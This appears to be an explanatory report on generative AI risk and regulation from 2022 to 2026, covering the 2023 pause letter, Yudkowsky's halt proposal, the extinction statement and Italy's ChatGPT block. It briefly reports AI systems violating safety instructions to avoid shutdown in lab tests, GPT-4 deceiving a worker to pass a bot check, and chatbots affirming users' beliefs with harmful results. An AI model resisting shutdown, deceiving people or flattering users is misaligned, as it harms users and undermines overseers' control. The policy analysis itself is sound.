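# Public positions on generative AI risk and regulation, 2022 to 2026

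## Generative AI, its risks and three attitudes to regulation

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. It became a public policy issue after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Legislators, companies and researchers have since argued about how to regulate it. Some would wait to regulate until someone shows a harm that existing law cannot handle. Others want binding rules immediately, and a third group wants to restrict development before harm occurs.

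Developers build these systems by training a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, on vast collections of text, pictures or other data. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Nobody programs the model's behaviour line by line, and researchers still understand its inner workings poorly. Newer systems include agents, which operate other software to carry out a task with little supervision.

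Most of the argument concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and in particular frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. This group changes quickly; OpenAI's GPT-4 belonged to it in early 2023 but had long dropped out by 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies can build one.

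ChatGPT was free to try and needed no technical skill. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), it reached 100 million users in two months, and conversational AI had more than a billion weekly users by mid-2026. The report adds that the internet took about 15 years after the arrival of the World Wide Web to reach a billion users. Legislators faced a product that could draft a school essay or a fraudulent email, and that private companies understood far better than governments did. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) says that legislators may stifle the technology if they act against every hypothetical risk, but may lose the chance to steer it if they hold back.

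### Four kinds of risk

People who disagree about regulation often have different dangers in mind, and it helps to keep four kinds apart.

The United Nations panel lists several present harms: AI-generated child sexual abuse material, fabricated sexual images of real people (mostly women), and severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, among people whose chatbots agreed with whatever they believed. Present harms also include discrimination by automated systems and lost work, although the evidence on lost work is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

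Deliberate misuse covers fraud, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Evidence of the weapons risk comes more from testing. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices build such weapons.

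Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. At its worst it is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

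The fourth kind of risk, concentration of power, can arise without a malfunction or criminal use. According to the same panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters in 2025 and China held 15%, while private firms produced 91% of notable models. A few companies therefore make the decisions about safeguards and access. The panel warned that such concentration could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

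Reducing one of these risks can make another worse. When a developer publishes a model with open weights, anyone can download, run and alter it. That weakens the largest firms' control over the technology, but it also leaves the developer with almost no way to prevent misuse. A legislator who worries mainly about monopoly and one who worries mainly about weapons may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same bill on open weights.

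### Three attitudes and four camps

Regulatory restraint is the position that new rules should wait for evidence of harm that existing law cannot handle. Its supporters would first apply the laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products. Action now is the position that governments should make binding rules at once, for harms already seen or for testing and reporting, while development continues. Preemptive restriction goes further: governments should stop, cap or license development or use before anyone has shown harm. (Federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by national law, is a separate matter despite the similar word.)

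The difference between action now and preemptive restriction can be small. A law that requires a company to test a model and report the results leaves the company free to release it, but if a regulator must approve the results before release, the law imposes a licensing requirement.

The words "caution" and "moratorium" are ambiguous in this debate because each can apply to the technology or to lawmaking. A senator who urges caution may want companies to develop AI more slowly or the Senate to legislate more slowly. In 2023 campaigners asked for a moratorium on training the most powerful models, and in 2025 members of the US Congress proposed one on state AI laws.

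The camps in the debate are groups of people united mostly by a shared fear or hope, whereas the three attitudes are positions on regulation. The safety camp is mainly concerned with catastrophe from advanced AI, through misuse or loss of control. The ethics camp is mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does more good than harm and that most new rules would impede it. The populist camp, which has members on the left and the right, opposes the AI industry's power, its data centres and its effect on jobs.

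In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, the policy analyst Lam Tran (2025) set out what several of these groups ask for. Right-wing populists, as described in The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, want to limit minors' access to chatbots and restrict the building of data centres. Restrictions on data centres also have support elsewhere. New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium after its governor, Kathy Hochul, worked with a progressive state senator, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

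| Camp | What some of its members have asked for | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | More research and voluntary company commitments | Restraint |
| Safety | Safety plans and independent audits for large models | Action now |
| Safety | Licences for frontier models, or a global halt | Preemptive restriction |
| Ethics | Bias audits of hiring software; antitrust action against AI firms | Action now |
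| Accelerationist | Voluntary standards; a ten-year bar on state AI laws | Restraint |
| Populist | Limits on minors' use of chatbots | Action now |
| Populist | A stop to new data centres | Preemptive restriction |

People in the safety camp also disagree about how their own views divide. The physicist Max Tegmark (2025) split the camp in two in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* One side considers superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to be inevitable, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. In Tegmark's experience, these people tend to favour voluntary commitments. The other side rejects the race and tends to want binding standards like those for medicines. Several readers disputed this division. One held that a person can work for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and still think that a fairly responsible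 developer should not stop alone. These views are compatible, so a person's view of the race does not determine their view of regulation.

### Maps of the debate

Most attempts to map the whole debate divide it into three groups. The best-known version is the *AI Triad*, from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. In it, accelerationists see AI as a force for progress, safetyists fear existential risk, and sceptics distrust predictions of both salvation and doom and focus on how AI deepens existing inequalities. People online often use the labels boosters, doomers and realists instead. These groups match the Triad's fairly well, but the label "realist" implies that one side is right.

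The division into three groups does explain why alliances change with the question. Doomers and realists agree that AI needs more regulation. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be today's priority, while boosters and doomers both expect very powerful AI soon. At a public debate in Toronto in 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell both argued that it does not, but for different reasons. LeCun trusted engineers to solve the problems. Mitchell doubted that AI would become capable enough to pose one in the near term, and worried more about disinformation and jobs.

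Each of these schemes leaves some people out. The triad omits populists, who often object to the industry itself, and people who think first of national security. *AI Risks* (2023), by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, includes the second group. It describes doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about terrorists or an arms race with China, some from conviction and some because money is at stake. But it gives little room to people who simply expect AI to do a great deal of good. More oddly, the scheme of boosters, doomers and realists is a poor fit for the heads of the leading AI companies, several of whom have said that AI could be catastrophic and have continued to build it.

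Another set of labels sorts people by their beliefs about the technology rather than their fears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists three views of AI: as a mirage, as a normal technology, or as an autonomous power. These labels separate two kinds of sceptic whom the triad groups together. One thinks the claims for AI are largely hype. The other, represented by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI to change society as electricity or the internet did, at a pace that institutions can influence. The newsletter Slow Boring similarly observes that most opponents of the doomers are less optimistic about AI than doubtful of its power. Sorting by beliefs about the technology misses differences in values, since two people may agree entirely on what AI can do and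 still disagree about whether a company should have that much power.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) found in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the conflict between the ethics and safety camps is usually exaggerated. The camps do disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and the safety camp's thinking is mainly utilitarian, while the ethics camp prioritizes people who are already the most burdened. Yet both want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals. Justen warns in *A guide to the AI tribes* that views vary so much within a group that membership does not reveal what a person believes, a caution that applies to every map here.

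### Precaution, permission and timing

The three attitudes rest on older ideas about who must prove what. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat. It comes from environmental policy, and *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) dates its first formal adoption to a 1972 conference on the human environment. A stronger version bars an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and human rights law, arguing that because states must protect life, they must regulate a possible threat of extinction even if its probability is unclear, since conclusive evidence may arrive too late. The standard objection to the strong version, made by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it forbids every course of action, because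 rules can also cause deaths, for instance by delaying a medicine.

Permissionless innovation, a phrase associated with the policy analyst Adam Thierer, puts the burden of proof on regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends it as a default rule under which people may develop and sell new things unless a regulator has clear evidence of harm. The defence depends on the point that when a rule prevents an invention, the public never learns what it lost, so regulators will tend to underestimate the losses from precaution. Supporters accept that some technologies will do harm and that the law should then respond. This is workable for harms that courts can compensate or legislators can correct afterwards, but the case is much weaker for harms that nobody could correct.

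The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, is about whether a technology can still be corrected. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Later the need is plain, but people and businesses depend on the technology, so change is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome and recommended rules that adapt as evidence comes in. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

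Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem an "evidence dilemma". They add that rules also become entrenched, a point supporters of restraint often make. A legislature that acts too early may lock in an ineffective measure, along with agencies and compliance departments that have an interest in keeping it. The dilemma therefore supports no attitude to regulation by itself, since it favours early action where the technology would be harder to reverse than the rule, and waiting where the opposite is true.

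### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how people can share a method and still disagree about a law. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 billion dollars, and that a rule costing 10 billion dollars would halve the chance of it. Write *p* for the chance without the rule. The rule then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × *p* × 10,000 billion dollars, and it pays for itself if

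0.5 × *p* × 10,000 > 10, that is, if *p* > 0.2%.

Suppose a rule would cost 10 billion dollars and prevent a possible AI disaster that would cost 5 trillion. Someone who puts the chance of the disaster at 10% expects the rule to save 500 billion dollars and will find opposition to it reckless, while someone who puts the chance at 0.01% expects it to save only 500 million and will find it wasteful. They can disagree this much even if both do the arithmetic correctly and care equally about the victims. Researchers' published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differ by at least as much.

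The break-even chance moves when the other figures do.

| Version of the invented case | Break-even chance | Verdict at 10% | Verdict at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2% | For | Against |
| The measure costs 1,000 billion dollars | 20% | Against | Against |
| The loss is 100 times larger | 0.002% | For | For |
| 60% chance that the rule halves the risk, 40% that it raises it by half | 1% | For | Against |

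The second line shows why a person can be seriously worried and still oppose a halt. Stopping development has greater drawbacks than a reporting duty, so justifying it requires a higher probability of harm or a much larger effect.

Irreversibility matters mainly through the third line. Humanity can recover from a large financial loss but not from extinction, so a dollar figure may greatly understate what is at stake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) argued for this reason that AI should be developed slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. In one set of calculations in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even small risks of extinction. Irreversibility also changes the value of waiting. Waiting a year for research that will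 settle the matter does little harm if nothing irreparable can happen in that year, but if something can, the research may come too late to be of use.

The fourth argument is that the rule itself may not work. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulation often displaces harm instead of eliminating it, because companies and users adapt. An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark expected that a ban on superintelligence would drive companies or nations to develop AI in secret, which would make it more dangerous. If a rule is as likely to raise the risk by half as to cut it by half, its expected benefit is zero and no value of *p* justifies the expense. A high estimate of the danger is therefore a reason to look for a measure that works, but only sometimes a reason to support the one proposed.

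Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole procedure. As summarised in the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that insurers can price a risk from records of past losses, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. They would make gathering evidence a policy goal and spend on resilience, meaning defences that help across many possible futures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they contrast resilience with attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which they consider brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. The objection is a good one against anybody who presents 10% or 0.01% as a measurement, but legislators must still choose. One who accepts the invented rule's stated cost and effect but votes against it has acted as if the chance were below 0.2%, even without a figure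 in mind.

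## The calls to stop development in spring 2023

The idea of restricting AI preemptively reached a wide public in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models. The same day, TIME magazine published an article demanding an indefinite worldwide halt. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority issued an order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The order was the only one of the three to stop anything, and the authority's reasons were unrelated to extinction or a race between companies.

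### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs could continue to sell their existing systems and do other research. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

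That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and like the strong precautionary principle, it puts the burden on the developer. The institute claimed ample legal precedent for it, but cited as its example the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). Those require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much easier test to pass.

The signatories' main reason for the request was competition between the labs, which they said were in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, or become minds that might one day replace humans, and they objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". People with quite different fears could agree with some of this. The notes cite both Nick Bostrom's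 *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the safety camp, and a well-known paper from the ethics camp by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The signatories also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had arrived.

When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter that day, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed, as his research institute, Mila, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The count later reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that some early names were false, because someone shared the letter before its planned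 release and pranksters added people who had never seen it. It also acknowledged that some genuine signatories disagreed with parts of the text. The list is therefore good evidence that scientists and executives were concerned, but weaker evidence that they wanted this particular pause.

No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Altman had an interest in saying so, but the complaint was fair because the letter gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but this would still have needed some guesswork because OpenAI had not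 published the figure for GPT-4.

The public was more favorable to the idea. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, cites YouGov polls of the British and American public in which 82% preferred to slow AI development down. However, the polls came from advocacy groups, and it is easy to favor slowing down when the question mentions no drawbacks. By the autumn, the Future of Life Institute was still calling for an immediate pause, now on any AI that failed safety standards the institute had drawn up.

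### The companion paper

On 12 April 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a list of seven recommendations for governments to follow whether or not companies stopped training. It is much more specific than the letter, and later laws can be checked against it.

| Demand | Main details |
|---|---|
| Audits | Accredited outside auditors test general-purpose models, models trained with a lot of computing power, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Developers need a certificate before deployment. |
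| Control of computing power | A developer must complete a risk assessment before it gets access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments monitor data centres, and chip and cloud suppliers check who their customers are. |
| Agencies | National regulators set thresholds, demand impact assessments, enforce the rules and keep records of safety incidents. An international body eventually coordinates them. |
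| Liability | Developers of general-purpose AI, and of AI for critical functions, are strictly liable for harm. They share liability with a business that deploys the system with their permission. |
| Leak prevention | Developers must put identifying watermarks in the models themselves. |
| Research funding | Governments spend much more on technical safety research, including at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory. |
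| Marking of AI content | Standards let people tell whether content is synthetic. Chatbots disclose that they are chatbots, and AI systems put the user's interests ahead of the developer's. |

Most of these demands fall under "action now". The audits and the control of computing power come closer to preemptive restriction, since a compulsory certificate is in effect a licence to release a model, and a compulsory risk assessment that an official can reject is in effect a licence to train one. The institute took the idea of certification from the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act. It compared this with the voluntary framework in the United States, under which a company could identify a risk to society and accept it.

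Strict liability means a developer must pay for the damage even if nobody proves it was careless. The institute thought this would give companies a financial reason to be careful, and that ordinary rules would work poorly for systems that their developers did not understand. The proposal for agencies followed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek.

The institute argued for more research money by comparing private investment in AI, which was nearly 100 billion dollars in 2022, with the number of people working full-time on making AI safe, which was only about 100 worldwide. It conceded that the second figure was probably too low, but even several times as many people would have been a tiny workforce compared with the industry's.

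The demand for measures against leaks looks weaker. Someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA model in early March, and Meta had not found out who. A watermark may help a company identify a leaked copy and sue the person responsible, but it won't help the company recover the other copies.

### Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had warned about advanced AI for two decades, declined to sign the pause letter because he thought its demands did not go far enough. In TIME, he argued that the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and that developers might cross that line without noticing. He expected that building such an AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that the AI would be pursuing some other goal and have a use for the matter people are made of, so it would not need to hate them to kill them.

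Yudkowsky argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the more than 60 years the field had needed to reach its current abilities. He also argued that engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone who could learn from it.

He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for any training run and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

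Many readers took this last point as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note two days later, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that the allies should carry them out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

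The plan could cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent, so it is hard to defend unless extinction is nearly certain without it. Yudkowsky does little in the article to justify that near-certainty. His comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program, make it plausible that people would lose a conflict with a much more intelligent system, but they don't establish that there would be a conflict. He bases that prediction on the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human life.

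### The extinction statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies, who could hardly have signed either of the earlier texts, signed this one.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, who had recently left Google. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, and people outside the field, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

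Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The Decoder noted the absence of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and of Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had supported the pause letter and had just asked the US Senate for more regulation. LeCun's absence is unsurprising given the position he took in the Toronto debate. Musk and Wozniak did not sign either. Not every absence was a refusal, and few of these people had explained theirs by the day of publication.

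Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Meyer that a longer text might have obscured the main message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer had a less generous explanation for the company heads' support, which was that the sentence made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. The statement showed that the people building frontier models would publicly treat extinction as a serious possibility, but signing it did not imply support for a halt. Altman signed it after criticising the pause letter, and supporters of voluntary research and supporters of licences could both sign it. Bender, whose paper the pause letter had cited, objected that talk of extinction distracted from the harm companies were already doing.

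### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian authority, the Garante, needed no theory about future AI. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a regulator temporarily limit a company's use of personal data. After heavy press coverage of ChatGPT and a data breach on 20 March, it opened an urgent investigation. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out its four findings:

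- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT gave out false information about people, contrary to the rule that personal data must be accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13.

The order covered the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access there in response, and Altman said that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, The Decoder (2023) reported. The two sides held a video meeting on 5 April. Six days later, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures and set a deadline of 30 April for the first seven. The authority promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had carried out those seven.

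OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users in Italy before they signed up. It had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. To train on users' data, it could no longer rely on its contract with them and needed either their consent or a "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that requires a company to weigh its interests against the individual's. If it relied on legitimate interest, it had to let users opt out. Finally, users in Italy had to pass an age gate, which only required them to state their age.

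The remaining two measures required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May. The authority wanted the new system to exclude children under 13 and older minors who lacked their parents' consent.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI agreed to more transparency and more rights for users, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reported that the company applied many of the changes across Europe.

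The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly because the company had not carried out the information campaign. In March 2026 a judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the wrong regulator had imposed it. Under the GDPR, a company with an established base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its activities across the Union. Ireland's regulator took on this role for OpenAI in February 2024, so the Italian authority should have handed over the case. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

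The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that this had been Europe's only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch, so no fine from that period survives. It also credits the temporary block with changing the product within weeks, so on this record the block achieved more than the fine.

Italy's block on ChatGPT has only limited bearing on the case for a training halt. One regulator acted alone against one company that wanted to keep its customers, and anyone could check whether the website worked in Italy. OpenAI remained free to develop its next model. The episode also gives some support to restraint in making new regulations, because the authority used a law that predated ChatGPT.

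### The argument for a halt

The texts of spring 2023 differ in tone and demands, but the case for stopping development can be stated as five premises and a conclusion.

1. If development continues, companies will probably build AI that surpasses people at most tasks.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want, or how to tell beforehand which new model will be dangerous.
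3. A system of that kind, outside human control, could cause extinction or another loss that humanity could never reverse.
4. Safety research will not catch up while companies race, and no company will stop alone.
5. Governments can stop the training of more powerful models, and doing so would cost less than the expected loss it prevents.
6. Governments should therefore stop such training until developers can show that it is safe.

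Yudkowsky would replace "could" in the third premise with "almost certainly would". The pause letter needs only "could", because it asks developers to prove that their systems are safe rather than asking critics to prove that they are dangerous.

There was already good evidence in 2023 that AI would keep improving. The institute cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of the model by Microsoft researchers. It also cited an estimate that OpenAI had used about eight times as much computing power for GPT-4 as anyone had used for any other model. The prediction that AI would overtake people at most tasks was an extrapolation from these results, but progress since then has made it considerably more plausible.

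The companies' own admissions were also good evidence that nobody could make such systems safe. OpenAI said it planned to have a future AI help with the problem. The institute pointed to a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on a freelance site into solving a puzzle that websites use to block bots. People had prompted the model to attempt this, so the test showed that it could deceive, but not whether a model would do so for its own purposes.

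The evidence that AI could cause extinction was mostly theoretical. It came from books and papers on how a capable system might come to seek power, along with a survey in which many AI researchers gave serious weight to the possibility of extinction. There was no comparable past event. The evidence for a race was much more concrete. In February, Microsoft head Satya Nadella had said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance", and several companies had cut their responsible AI teams.

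In November 2023, *AI Policy Proposals* argued for capping all training at GPT-4's level, estimated at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because nobody could rule out that training a more capable model would cause an extinction event. Companies have since trained many more capable models, and none has caused one. This suggests that the proposed line was far below the dangerous level, and that the cap would have denied the public useful products for several years without preventing an extinction in that time. It does not refute the argument that nobody could rule out an extinction. A supporter can also reply that safety researchers needed those years, and that surviving weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

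### Objections to a halt

Many critics accepted that the danger might be real and doubted that a halt would reduce it.

Yudkowsky thought six months was too short because safety research needed decades, and the institute conceded in its companion paper that governments might not fully achieve its seven recommendations in that time. It replied that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments started, and that the campaign could create the political will for slower measures. The first argument has some merit, as legislators find it hard to write rules for a technology that changes between drafts. But the companion paper also describes the pause differently from the letter, as lasting "until they have protocols in place" that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. On that reading, six months is only the minimum. The objection then loses its force, but the institute is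 asking for something far more demanding, with no end date.

Another objection was that if the companies that signed up stopped development, others in China or elsewhere might continue, and the most careful developers would lose their lead. The institute replied that very few companies could train a model beyond GPT-4 and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. The estimate of OpenAI's lead in computing power makes this argument believable for 2023, but the argument does not support a ten-year halt.

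The institute added that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. This may convince a government that already fears the technology, but one that does not will see a chance to get ahead. A long halt therefore requires either a shared belief in the danger or a way to coerce those who do not share it, which is why Yudkowsky endorsed airstrikes. He did have a good answer to people who thought it was hopeless to stop because others would continue. He wrote that many researchers privately felt the same way and kept working for that reason. An outside authority can solve this kind of problem by stopping everyone at once.

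A more technical objection is that a ban on training could create what researchers call a compute overhang, a stockpile of unused computing power. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during the ban, then use everything they had accumulated in one very large run when it ended. Society would then face a sudden jump in AI capabilities instead of a series of smaller steps.

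Suppose, using an invented growth rate, that the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After a six-month pause, the next model can use twice as much as before, which is a normal increase that arrives late. After a three-year halt, it can use 2⁶, or 64 times as much. The objection is therefore weak against the pause letter but serious against a long halt that ends suddenly. Governments could avoid the jump by raising the permitted level in stages, or by limiting chips as well as training, as Yudkowsky's plan to shut down the clusters would do. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they expected a long halt, so the stockpile might be smaller than the example implies.

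Finally, critics doubted that anyone could verify a halt. The institute replied that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few companies could supply them. Governments could inspect data centres, make cloud companies identify their customers, and require chips with built-in software that alerts regulators to an unauthorised training run. Some of this did not yet exist, and the institute itself reported that Chinese companies were already renting computing power from cloud providers to get around American export controls.

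Better algorithms make a cap on computing power harder to enforce each year. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year (another invented rate), after ten years a model as capable as GPT-4 would need about a thousandth of the original amount. A cap of 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to roughly 2 × 10²², less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, by the institute's estimate of the gap between the two models. Inspectors would then have to monitor many ordinary data centres instead of a handful of giant ones.

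The difficulty of verifying compliance thus did little to justify rejecting a six-month pause by a few known companies in 2023, but it remains a strong reason to doubt a halt that has to last for decades. *AI Policy Proposals* conceded that nobody yet knew how to maintain a pause for more than a few years, and asked researchers to prioritize the question.

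## The case for acting on harms already present

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about language models, but the paper's four listed authors rejected the letter on 31 March. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. They said that companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products, that synthetic media spread old prejudices and made information less trustworthy, and that a few people were gaining too much power.

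They also objected to the way the letter described AI. If people think of a chatbot as a mind, they may trust it too much, and they may blame the software for harm when they should blame the company that built it. Gebru and colleagues called for regulation with these main elements:

- People can always tell when they are looking at synthetic media.
- Companies document and disclose their training data and the architecture of their models.
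- Companies have to make their tools safe, and are accountable for what the tools produce.
- The law protects workers from exploitation.

Advocates of acting on present harms wanted a say in the rules for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers, migrants subject to automated border checks, and the workers who filter disturbing output.

The statement was too harsh in one respect. It said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but the letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and it objected to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the statement quoted with approval. The statement also supported the letter's call for watermarks. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's companion paper asked for audits, liability and the marking of synthetic content, so the two groups' demands overlapped a good deal. However, neither the letter nor the companion paper's seven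 recommendations dealt with data workers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

### What the case assumes

Gebru and colleagues assumed that harm from AI follows from companies' choices. They described the race to build larger models as a series of profit-driven decisions that regulation could change. The pause letter's signatories also thought people could choose to stop, but they worried about systems that even a careful company could not control.

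A second assumption is that governments can enforce many existing rights immediately. Casovan and Shankar, in *Generative AI Needs Guardrails, Not a Pause*, pointed out that American law already prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct, and that the Federal Trade Commission intended to apply it to generative AI. Italy also used existing law when it blocked ChatGPT. On this point the ethics camp is close to regulatory restraint, but it also wants new duties, partly because existing rights can be hard to use. An artist cannot easily sue an AI company for using a painting if the company keeps its training data secret. Casovan and Shankar also wanted independent audits and certification, though their employer, the Responsible AI Institute, was developing a certification scheme and so had an interest in the idea.

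The third assumption is that forecasts of superintelligence serve the companies building it. Bristow and colleagues list several ways they could. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It also lets executives present themselves as the only people who understand the danger, and ask for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell. These are good reasons to be suspicious of executives, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. Bengio and Hinton made similar forecasts without running an AI company.

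These assumptions reflect a disagreement about the technology. Bristow and colleagues found that the ethics camp generally thinks AI is extremely unlikely to escape control in the foreseeable future, if that is possible at all. Gebru and colleagues put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks and treat it as imaginary. AI progress since 2023 has made that part of their statement much less convincing, but their complaints about workers, data and power do not depend on it.

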